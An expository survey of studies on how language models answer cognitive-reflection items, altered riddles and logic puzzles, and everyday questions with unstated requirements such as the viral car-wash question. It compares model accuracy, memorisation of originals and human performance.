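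A model can easily pick up such rules from examples in its prompt. Hagendorff and colleagues gave davinci-003 solved examples before each question. On the widgets variants, its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples, because the answer is always a duration stated in the question. On the lily-pads variants, where the rule is to subtract one, it rose from 12% to 92% after seven. On the bat-and-ball problems, it rose from 0% to 78% after 30. Training on thousands of similar problems might have the same effect, so accuracy on the 200 questions doesn't show whether a model has learned a rule or can deal with new traps.

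A new structure makes the rule fail as well. Suppose a glove and two balls cost $1.30 together, and the glove costs $1.00 more than one ball. Three times the price of a ball plus $1.00 is $1.30, so a ball costs 10 cents. Simple subtraction gives 30 cents, and the rule from the bat-and-ball problem gives 15 cents, so a wrong answer may even show which shortcut the model took. But a new structure can also make the problem harder, which is why it needs a matched control. Semantic illusions are less open to learned rules because each contains a different mistake. (Other researchers alter familiar riddles to remove the trick, so that the remembered solution becomes the error.)

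### Changed questions and newer models

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used templates to generate 200 variants of each CRT problem. They tested OLMo3, a family of open models with published copies from many points during training. For each problem, they compared the probability a model assigned to the correct answer with the probability it assigned to the intuitive wrong answer, rather than having it write out an answer.

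The version with 7 billion parameters mostly favoured the intuitive wrong answer on the bat-and-ball and lily-pads variants throughout training. The version with 32 billion switched suddenly between that answer and the correct one, even late in training. Scores on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematics word problems and general knowledge, stayed stable. Two copies of the same model saved close together in training could therefore have similar benchmark scores but opposite tendencies on a reflection problem.

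Other tests in the same study showed the same pattern. In one, the model is given three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then must solve a fourth whose answer is not 4. The larger model's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. These were unfinished models that had to answer without writing out any steps, so a finished reasoning model may be much more stable.

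For commercial models, the nearest evidence comes from probability puzzles. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight pairs of models, one in each pair with step-by-step reasoning and one without, on 50 textbook exercises and 20 problems with a counterintuitive answer. Accuracy averaged 96% on the exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84%. Nine of the 16 configurations scored above 99% on the exercises, so those scores were of little use for predicting how the nine would rank on the counterintuitive problems.

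Part of the gap may be due to difficulty, because Avena and colleagues describe the counterintuitive problems as more complex and did not write a matched control for each. A separate comparison controls for difficulty better. The models were almost perfect on famous probability paradoxes in their usual form, except for Simpson's paradox, but performance fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the paradoxes and kept the same mathematics. The effect of familiarity may be larger than this, since some of the stronger models recognised the original problem through the disguise. The researchers also mention, without giving figures, that the latest models no longer make the old errors on classic cognitive tests. The improvement since GPT-3 is therefore real on familiar questions but only partly carries over to disguised ones.

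### Writing new items

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked models to write CRT items instead of answering them. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and DeepSeek Reasoner. Each model had to produce four items in each of eight sessions. It had to invent the items in half the sessions and supply existing trick questions from outside the CRT in the other half.

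A valid item had to be clear, require no more than simple mathematics, and have a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one. It could not be a published CRT item or a superficial variation of one. Three language models judged every item, and an item failed if any of them objected. The model that wrote a failed item then explained the failure and wrote itself advice in three forms (keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions). It tried again with each form of advice, and once more with none.

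Of the 256 first attempts, 59 were valid, a failure rate of 77%. After reflection, the failure rate averaged 56% across the four kinds of retry, counting items that had been valid from the start. The failure rate fell more when the models could use existing questions (from 71% to 40%) than when they had to invent new ones (from 83% to 72%).

Of the retries that failed, 85.4% had the same type of fault as before, but 74.7% would have matched even if the faults had been drawn at random from the overall mix. The excess of about 11 percentage points suggests that the models often failed to act on their own criticism. Retrying with no advice also worked about as well as retrying with keywords or instructions, so much of the improvement probably came from having another attempt. In one case, o4-mini reasoned that the lily-pads problem was not part of the CRT and submitted it, then submitted it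 again after reflection.

The exact failure rates depend on the judges. Two people checked a fifth of the items, and their agreed labels matched the judges' only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper reports that reasoning models gained less from reflection than the others, but its results for each model give an average gain of about 22 percentage points in both groups.

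Writing a CRT item is very different from answering one because the writer has to satisfy several conditions at once and many results are acceptable, whereas the bat-and-ball problem has one correct answer and one lure. Knowing the published items helps a model answer the CRT, but it also makes it easy for the model to copy them when it has to write something new. Many of the rejected items were existing CRT problems or variations on them. The potato-and-camera problem was a good test question for Hagendorff and colleagues, but it would have been rejected here as a variation of the bat-and-ball problem.

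## Familiar puzzles changed so that the remembered answer is wrong

A model may solve a famous riddle because its training data contained the solution. To test for this, researchers change one condition so that the original answer is wrong, then compare the model's accuracy on the two versions.

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people often miss because they picture a man. If the riddle is changed to say that the surgeon is the boy's father, and then asks how the two are related, the answer is in the text. A model that replies "she is his mother" has answered the original riddle instead. Someone who has never heard the original has no reason to make this mistake, but a model that has memorised it may repeat the famous answer.

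Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai used an altered version of this riddle in a 2025 study, according to The Brighter Side's *AI fails at ethical reasoning in medical scenarios, study finds*. They asked seven models each of their questions ten times. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025), they report that the models often gave the expected answer instead of adapting to the details.

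The method developed from tests that change a problem but keep its difficulty. GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, varies the numbers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of common models of the time fell when the numbers changed or the problem included irrelevant information. For *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Yan, Xu and colleagues told their puzzle writers to change each problem so that it needed a different kind of solution, because models could already cope with changes to the numbers alone.

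### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rode into town on Sunday, stayed one night and rode out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rode out on Monday, which is simply the next day. Another riddle asks how a horse tied to a 5-metre rope reached food 15 metres away. The answer is that the other end of the rope was not tied to anything. In the altered version, the rope is tied to a post, but the food is 3 metres away, so the horse can reach it.

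Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers excluded 87 of the 5,400 trials because the model gave no answer or its reasoning was ambiguous. Another language model marked the answers and classified the reasoning as literal or inventive (relying on wordplay or some other unusual reading). Its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 trials.

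The models averaged 84.9% correct on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. They reasoned inventively on 82.7% of the originals and still did so on 49.7% of the altered versions, which no longer needed it. Of their errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

The table gives each model's accuracy, along with the share of the original riddles that it could recite almost word for word.

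| Model | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
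| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Scores on the original riddles were a poor guide to scores on the altered ones. The rank correlation between the two was −0.30, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the originals but last on the altered versions, on which Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, came second. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less than two points apart on the originals but 51 points apart on the altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model ran in its thinking mode, so these results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

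To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They scored the continuation from 0 to 1 by how much of the original wording it reproduced in order, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word. All nine models could recite the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. Models that recited more riddles also tended to solve more of the originals (rank correlation 0.88).

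The researchers then compared recall with accuracy riddle by riddle. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. At those rates, an 80% chance of solving an original would rise to about 85%, and a 50% chance of solving an altered version would fall to about 43%. The effect is moderate, though, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could recall many riddles from memory and still answered most of the altered versions correctly.

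People showed the opposite pattern. The researchers asked 100 adults at Princeton University to answer three original and three altered riddles each, on paper and without a time limit. In the 573 answers left after exclusions, people solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. They reasoned inventively on only 11.6% of the altered riddles. But the researchers had excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no remembered solution to misapply, whereas the models often did. The study therefore shows that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals, but it doesn't show whether people who do know them would avoid the models' mistake.

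### Puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues altered 97 well-known logic puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, because the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, which shifts all three remainders by the same amount, so they stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.

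The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it did so by working through the remainders and finding that they no longer ruled it out. It never mentioned the simple pairing. Malek and colleagues marked only the conclusion, so they counted the answer as correct. Accuracy can therefore understate how much a model relies on the original solution.

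All ten models did worse on the trivial puzzles than on the hard ones. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. The reasoning models generally did best on the altered versions. The researchers read the solutions and found that 22 of o1's 39 wrong answers reproduced the original puzzle's solution almost exactly, and another ten contained material from it.

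One of o1's mistakes was on an altered version of a classic psychology problem. In the original, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second answer, but it can't be the more likely one, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the altered version, the text states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 explained the well-known fallacy and chose bank teller, applying the correction it had learned for a human intuitive error to a question where that correction gives the wrong answer.

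As a control, Malek and colleagues also disguised 64 of the altered puzzles by changing the setting and vocabulary but keeping the logic, so that the chameleons, for example, became football fans. If the familiar wording causes errors, models should do better on the disguised versions, and all nine models tested did. Their average accuracy was 51.7% on the altered puzzles and 62.3% on the disguised ones. By that measure, the familiar wording explains about 11 points of the 48% error rate on the altered puzzles. The models still got about 38% of the disguised puzzles wrong.

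The 11 points may also be too high because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They told the writers to check that large models failed each altered puzzle, and to try another change if the models solved it. They kept a disguised version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. The first rule lowers scores on the altered puzzles and the second raises scores on the disguised ones. Neither rule invalidates the examples, but the averages don't show how often a model would fail on altered puzzles chosen without checking whether models failed them.

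Yan and colleagues found a larger drop with 158 pairs of puzzles in Chinese, most of them at primary school level. In one original, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 86% to 23%, and o1's from 86% to 30%. The average drop across all the models was 52 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference on the altered puzzles, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with it and 27% without.

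Here too, the choice of puzzles widens the gap, because the researchers picked originals that leading models could already solve. The text puzzles also included 32 with no solution, on which o1 scored 14% and DeepSeek-R1 3%. Some of the overall drop therefore comes from models failing to say that a problem can't be solved, which doesn't necessarily result from remembering a particular puzzle.

In these two studies, unlike with Fascendini and colleagues' riddles, models that scored higher on the original puzzles also tended to score higher on the altered versions. The rank correlation in Malek and colleagues' results is about 0.74, and Yan and colleagues report an ordinary correlation of 0.72. But both studies included weak models as well as strong ones. Among the nine configurations that scored above 80% on the originals in Yan and colleagues' results, the correlation is close to zero. A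 narrow range of scores weakens any correlation, so capability may still matter among these models. Still, someone choosing between two of the best models would have learned almost nothing from their original scores about how they would do on the altered puzzles.

### Recall and reasoning inside the model

The usual explanation for these errors is that a puzzle's wording triggers recall of its solution. An altered puzzle shares nearly all its text with the original. If the original and its solution appeared many times in the training data, a model is likely to follow that text with that solution, and changing one word may not be enough to prevent this.

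Writing out steps doesn't necessarily help, because the steps can also come from the remembered solution. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with reference solutions to the original and altered problems, and calculated the share of paragraphs that were closer to the original's solution. Accuracy changed little while this share was below about 40%, but fell sharply above that. In reasoning that led to wrong answers, the share tended to grow as the reasoning went on. The share measures similarity between texts, so it can't show that recall caused the errors, but the pattern fits the idea that a model can start from the altered problem and drift back to the familiar one.

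More direct evidence comes from the numbers inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. One can think of these as coordinates and look for a direction that separates one type of input from another. In March 2025, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates questions that need reasoning, such as a sum, from questions that need memory, such as the capital of a country. They took the activations at the last token of each question, just before the model starts its answer. For each layer, they subtracted the average for the memory questions from the average for the reasoning questions:

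r = mean(h | reasoning questions) − mean(h | memory questions)

Here h is the list of activations for one question, and r is the direction. In four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the two groups of questions separated clearly along r, even across different subjects and languages. A question's position along r also tended to rise with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question required, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 in the two models for which the researchers report this comparison.

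To test whether the direction r affects the answers, the researchers added αr to the models' activations h while the models were answering. A positive α pushes the activations towards reasoning, and a negative α towards memory. On reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, steering towards reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 29.2% to 44.7% and Llama 3 8B's from 24.2% to 33.5%, but Mistral 7B's only from 20.8% to 21.7%. Steering towards memory helped on memory questions, raising Gemma's accuracy from 37.5% to 50.1%.

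The researchers then steered the models on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems. Steering towards reasoning improved accuracy on both. Steering towards memory reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and slight steering towards memory improved GSM8K accuracy a little. This is what one would expect if the models had memorised some GSM8K problems and could still answer those from memory, but had to work out the variants.

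The experiment supports the idea that recall and reasoning are partly separate processes, and that a model can be pushed from one towards the other. It doesn't show that this direction explains errors on altered riddles, because Hong and colleagues didn't test any. They also derived the direction from different types of question, rather than from one question that a model sometimes answers from memory and sometimes works out. More reasoning didn't always help. When asked how fast a sound wave travels at four times the original frequency, Llama 3 8B calculated a quarter of the original speed. After a push towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on frequency.

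### The misprint objection

An altered puzzle can look like a mistake. If someone asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Monday, the question seems pointless, and a reader who knows the riddle may assume the writer got it wrong. A model that answers "his horse is called Sunday" may likewise be answering the question the writer seems to have meant. That would be reasonable if the question contained a real misprint, just as it can be helpful to overlook the wrong name in a semantic illusion.

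Much of the evidence doesn't distinguish this explanation from simple recall. The more familiar a riddle is to a model, the more likely the model is to repeat its solution, but also to treat unusual wording as a misprint. Both explanations therefore predict the odds ratio of 0.76. Both also predict that models will do better on Malek and colleagues' disguised puzzles, because a disguised puzzle doesn't look like a misprint. The human results in *The Riddle Riddle* don't distinguish the explanations either, because the participants may not have known the original riddles, in which case they had no reason to suspect a mistake.

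Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes guess that the question is wrong. In the Fibonacci rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows. In their altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population stays the same. One model dismissed this reading as trivial, decided the rabbits must be temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth. In another case, a model was told that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a well-known type of puzzle about moving discs between pegs. It took this for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

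To separate misreading from this kind of override, Jang and colleagues calculated accuracy only over attempts in which the start of the reasoning took account of the altered condition. On altered competition problems, 82% of attempts by the reasoning model QwQ-32B met this criterion, and 49% of those reached the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, 76% met it and 59% of those were correct, though the margins of error overlap. The measure excludes attempts that missed the change, but it can't rule out the misprint explanation, because a model could register the altered condition and then treat it as a mistake.

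The most direct test is to tell the model that there is no mistake. Yan and colleagues added an instruction that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally. Accuracy on the altered puzzles rose by about 5 points on average, compared with the original gap of 52 points. Some models gained more, with o1 rising from 30% to 41% and GPT-4.5 from 27% to 37%, so guessing at misprints probably explains some of their errors. But the instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the unaltered puzzles from 82% to 44%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, for example refusing to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

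In a further test, the model received the same instruction and saw the original puzzle with its solution before the altered one. The example makes the difference easier to notice, and the instruction indicates that it is deliberate. o1 then solved 49% of the altered puzzles, GPT-4.5 41% and DeepSeek-R1 29%. Unless these models disregarded the instruction, mistaking the change for a misprint can hardly explain most of their errors. But the test doesn't establish that the other errors came from recall, since it still included puzzles that have no solution. Yan and colleagues published it in April 2025, and newer models may respond differently to such an instruction.

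Another way to test the objection is to compare changes that could be slips with changes that could not. Fascendini and colleagues' riddles include both. Writing "Monday" for "Sunday" might be a slip. Another riddle has three girls who share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. The changed version gives them three umbrellas on a rainy walk, which nobody would write by accident. If models are mainly correcting suspected slips, they should do much better on riddles like this one, where the change is clearly deliberate.

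## Everyday choices with an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question spread quickly, and IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent.

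The intuitive answer is to walk, which is good advice for most trips of 50 metres. It is wrong here because of a requirement so obvious that the user doesn't state it. Unlike the altered puzzles, this question had no famous original whose solution a model could repeat, so the models had probably learned a general rule that people walk short distances. Like the semantic illusions, the question needs no mathematics.

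### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich put the question to models from 11 companies. He wrote the article for Opper, which sells access to many companies' models and uses the article to promote its own tools. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 42 said walk and 11 said drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

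| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Including Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) and GPT-OSS-120B (1) |
| 0 | 33 | Including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and all Llama and Mistral models |

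About 20% of the 530 answers were correct, almost the same share as on the first run. But some models did very differently than they had on that run. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly the first time and then got none of ten right, while GLM-4.7 answered incorrectly the first time and then got six of ten right.

General capability did not reliably predict correct answers either. Several of the newest models always answered correctly, but so did Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, old model. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro usually failed. GPT-5 was right seven times, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, which can allow different amounts of reasoning, so the settings may explain some of these differences.

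Rapidata, a company that collects people's judgements online, asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% said drive. Seven of the 53 models did better. (Wunderlich writes that 48 did worse, but his results give 46.) Some of the people who said walk may have answered carelessly, and others may have understood the question differently, for example as asking whether to go over on foot first to see if there was a queue.

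Some models gave the correct answer for reasons unrelated to needing the car at the wash. On the first run, Sonar and Sonar Pro answered "drive" on the grounds that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking would pollute more than driving 50 metres. In its ten later runs, Sonar gave the same argument but answered "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash but still answered "walk". A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so a more reliable test is to change the question and see whether the answer changes with it.

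### Distance against requirement

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, did this with seven open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. They asked about a car wash 100 metres away, began each model's reply with the word "Final:", and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the two possible next words. From these they calculated a score:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

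A positive score means that the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. Between these two answers alone, a score of s gives walking a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 makes the two equally likely, and a score of 2.2 gives walking a probability of 90%. At a score of 13.8, the probability of driving is about one in a million.

Six of the seven models preferred walking, with mean scores from +2.2 to +13.8. Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen3 scored +13.8 with 4 billion parameters, +4.7 with 8 billion, +12.0 with 14 billion and +5.9 with 32 billion. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. They worded each of the three errands, including the car wash, in six ways. The six models that preferred walking got only 9 of 108 answers right, none of them about the car wash.

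The tyre question is a doubtful test because driving on a flat tyre can damage the wheel. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues use driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action whose precondition isn't met. But excluding that question makes the six models' results even worse, with 3 correct answers out of 72.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going for coffee, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the need for the car settles the decision, the score for the car wash should stay below zero at every distance, and its curve should be flat. If the requirement is only one consideration among others, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower:

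s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

where d is the distance and δ is the shift that the requirement causes.

All seven models followed the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift from −2.0 to −10.1. For Qwen3-32B, the score at 10 metres was +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. As the distance grew, it first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The requirement therefore affected its answer, but it still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

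A flat curve is a demanding standard. Even a careful reasoner might be more certain about driving to a car wash 50 kilometres away than to one 50 metres away, because the distance is a second good reason to drive. The stronger evidence against the models is that the requirement shifted their answers too little. Walking leaves the car at home whatever the distance, so the requirement should outweigh any preference for walking, but in six models it did not. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job, five of the six models they tested chose correctly at every price, although their scores still changed with the price. A model that weighs a requirement against a lure can therefore answer correctly and consistently if it gives the requirement enough weight.

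The exception in the car wash test was GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving in all six wordings of the question and in 16 of its 18 prompts overall. Its mean score on the car wash was −2.4, or about a 92% probability of driving. Its curve also fell with distance, and its shift of −2.5 was smaller than most of the others. It answered correctly because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, a 71% probability of walking. With Qwen3-32B's stronger preference for walking, the same shift would have left its score at +5.9, and it would have failed.

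Its correct answers therefore don't show that it understood the requirement any better than the other models. In Wunderlich's test, which also required a reason, the same model answered "drive" in only one of ten runs. Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. Their models had to answer immediately, so the curves may look different for a model that writes out its reasoning first.

### The same choice without the requirement

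Most companies don't publish the probabilities behind their models' answers, but a researcher can still ask a model about the same choice with and without the requirement. For example, a user who wants to wash their car has to take it to the car wash, but a user who only wants to buy a gift card there doesn't. A model that says to drive in both cases may just favour driving, yet it would get full marks on a test that contained only the question about washing the car.

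Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of this kind, in which the two questions differ by one or a few words. For example, replacing "couch" with "lamp" means the object is no longer too heavy to carry. Five people judged each question, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four people agreed on the answer to each question and the two answers were opposite. In July 2026, ten models answered each question seven times.

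The table gives the share of correct answers when the requirement applied, first for all 100 scenarios and then for the 16 where an object has to be present, like the car at the car wash. The last column gives the share of wrong answers after the researchers removed the requirement.

| Model | Correct, all scenarios | Correct, object must be present | Wrong, requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
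| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 96% | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 85% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 48% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 39% |

An average over all the scenarios can hide a serious weakness. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the scenarios that resemble the car wash question, but it was always correct on the other four kinds, such as those where a shop doesn't offer the service or another step has to come first. One of the scenarios like the car wash question asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

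Li and colleagues subtract the last column from the first so that models get credit only for answers that change with the requirement. A model that always chooses the more demanding option gets 100% in both columns, so it scores zero. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro comes first at 0.88, and Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first to fourth at 0.82. The human raters scored 0.87, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

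On the everyday choices, Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an unstated requirement, but it often acted on one that didn't apply. It had a similar weakness on the altered riddles, where it came last.

In a broader set of 500 prompts given to 14 models, scenarios that required an object to be present were again the hardest, with 61.5% of answers correct. Average accuracy on the other kinds of scenario ranged from 82% to 93%. Li and colleagues also wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the lure for 19 scenarios, for example by placing the car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or 2 miles away. Accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the lure weakened, so the commercial models' answers also depended on how tempting the wrong option was.

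### Impossible tasks with plausible numbers

The car wash question offers a correct option, but in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the user asks for help with something impossible, and the details can prompt the model to start calculating. The researchers call the resulting error salience bias because the model focuses on conspicuous details and neglects an unstated condition.

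The 1,145 questions, originally in Chinese, fall into four groups. In the first, a tool lacks a property that the job requires, as when someone plans to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. In the second, the surroundings prevent the tool from working, as with a compass in a strong magnetic field. In the third, the plan violates the order of time or the limits of the body, as when a student plans to study the day after tomorrow to improve the mark on an exam that is already over. In the fourth and largest, someone offers something that isn't allowed under the rules, such as amusement park tokens at a supermarket checkout. On average, a question contains six numbers that don't affect whether the task is possible.

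A response passed only if it pointed out the problem and didn't go on to make the plan or calculation anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 44.5% and GPT-5.4 with 41.2%. The other eight scored below 30%, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest rate, 8.8%. All 12 models failed the same 207 questions.

These percentages don't show how often the models would fail in ordinary use because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the questions to expose weaknesses. They tried each draft question on one of four strong models, kept it if the model failed, and rewrote it to hide the problem better if the model passed. This may also have lowered the scores of those four models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, compared with the other eight.

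The ranking also depends on what counts as failure. GLM-5.1 passed 27.1% of the time, half as often as Claude Opus 4.7, but it missed the problem altogether slightly less often (28.6% against 31.1%). In 44% of its responses, it mentioned the problem early and then made the plan or calculation anyway. This might sometimes help the user more than stopping at the warning, for example if a model warns that a supermarket won't accept tokens and then works out the price in money.

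Wu and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took responses of this kind from four models and asked the same models about the fact alone, without the surrounding task. Between 90% and 97% of the new responses passed, and the researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. This conclusion is convincing for the responses they tested, but those responses had already mentioned the problem, so the result is weak evidence about responses that never mentioned it.

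The researchers tried adding an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible. The pass rate rose from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But they didn't report a comparison with similar tasks that are possible, so we can't tell whether the instruction also makes models object to reasonable requests. Li and colleagues found that such instructions rarely helped when they scored both versions of a pair. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a template that always produced the right answer to the car wash question mostly failed inside a longer prompt.

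Wu and colleagues also conclude that resistance to these traps closely follows general reasoning ability. They base this on how the models ranked in their own results, not on a correlation with scores from another benchmark. Their ranking conflicts with Li and colleagues' results. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96% of the scenarios like the car wash right and GPT-5.4 got 47%, but on the impossible tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 14.4% of the time and GPT-5.4 passed 41.2%. The two studies used different formats and scoring, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, of these two models, the one that did better on one kind of unstated requirement did worse on the other.

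### Newer models and a famous question

By June 2026, Opper's *I want to wash my car* had put the original question to 50 models, with one vote each. Of these, 36 voted to walk and 13 to drive. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were among those that answered "drive" and gave the reason that the car had to be there. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "walk". Smaller models sometimes did better than larger ones from the same company. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini answered "drive" and GPT-5.4 answered "walk". GPT-5.4 Pro also answered "drive", but on the grounds that walking 50 metres would take too much time and effort.

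A single vote is weak evidence about any of these models. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered correctly ten times out of ten in February, and it chose "drive" in a smaller poll by Opper, but in the 50-model poll it chose "walk" on the grounds that a cold start is bad for the engine. Claude Opus 4.8 chose "drive" in both the 50-model poll and an Opper poll of four models, all of which answered correctly.

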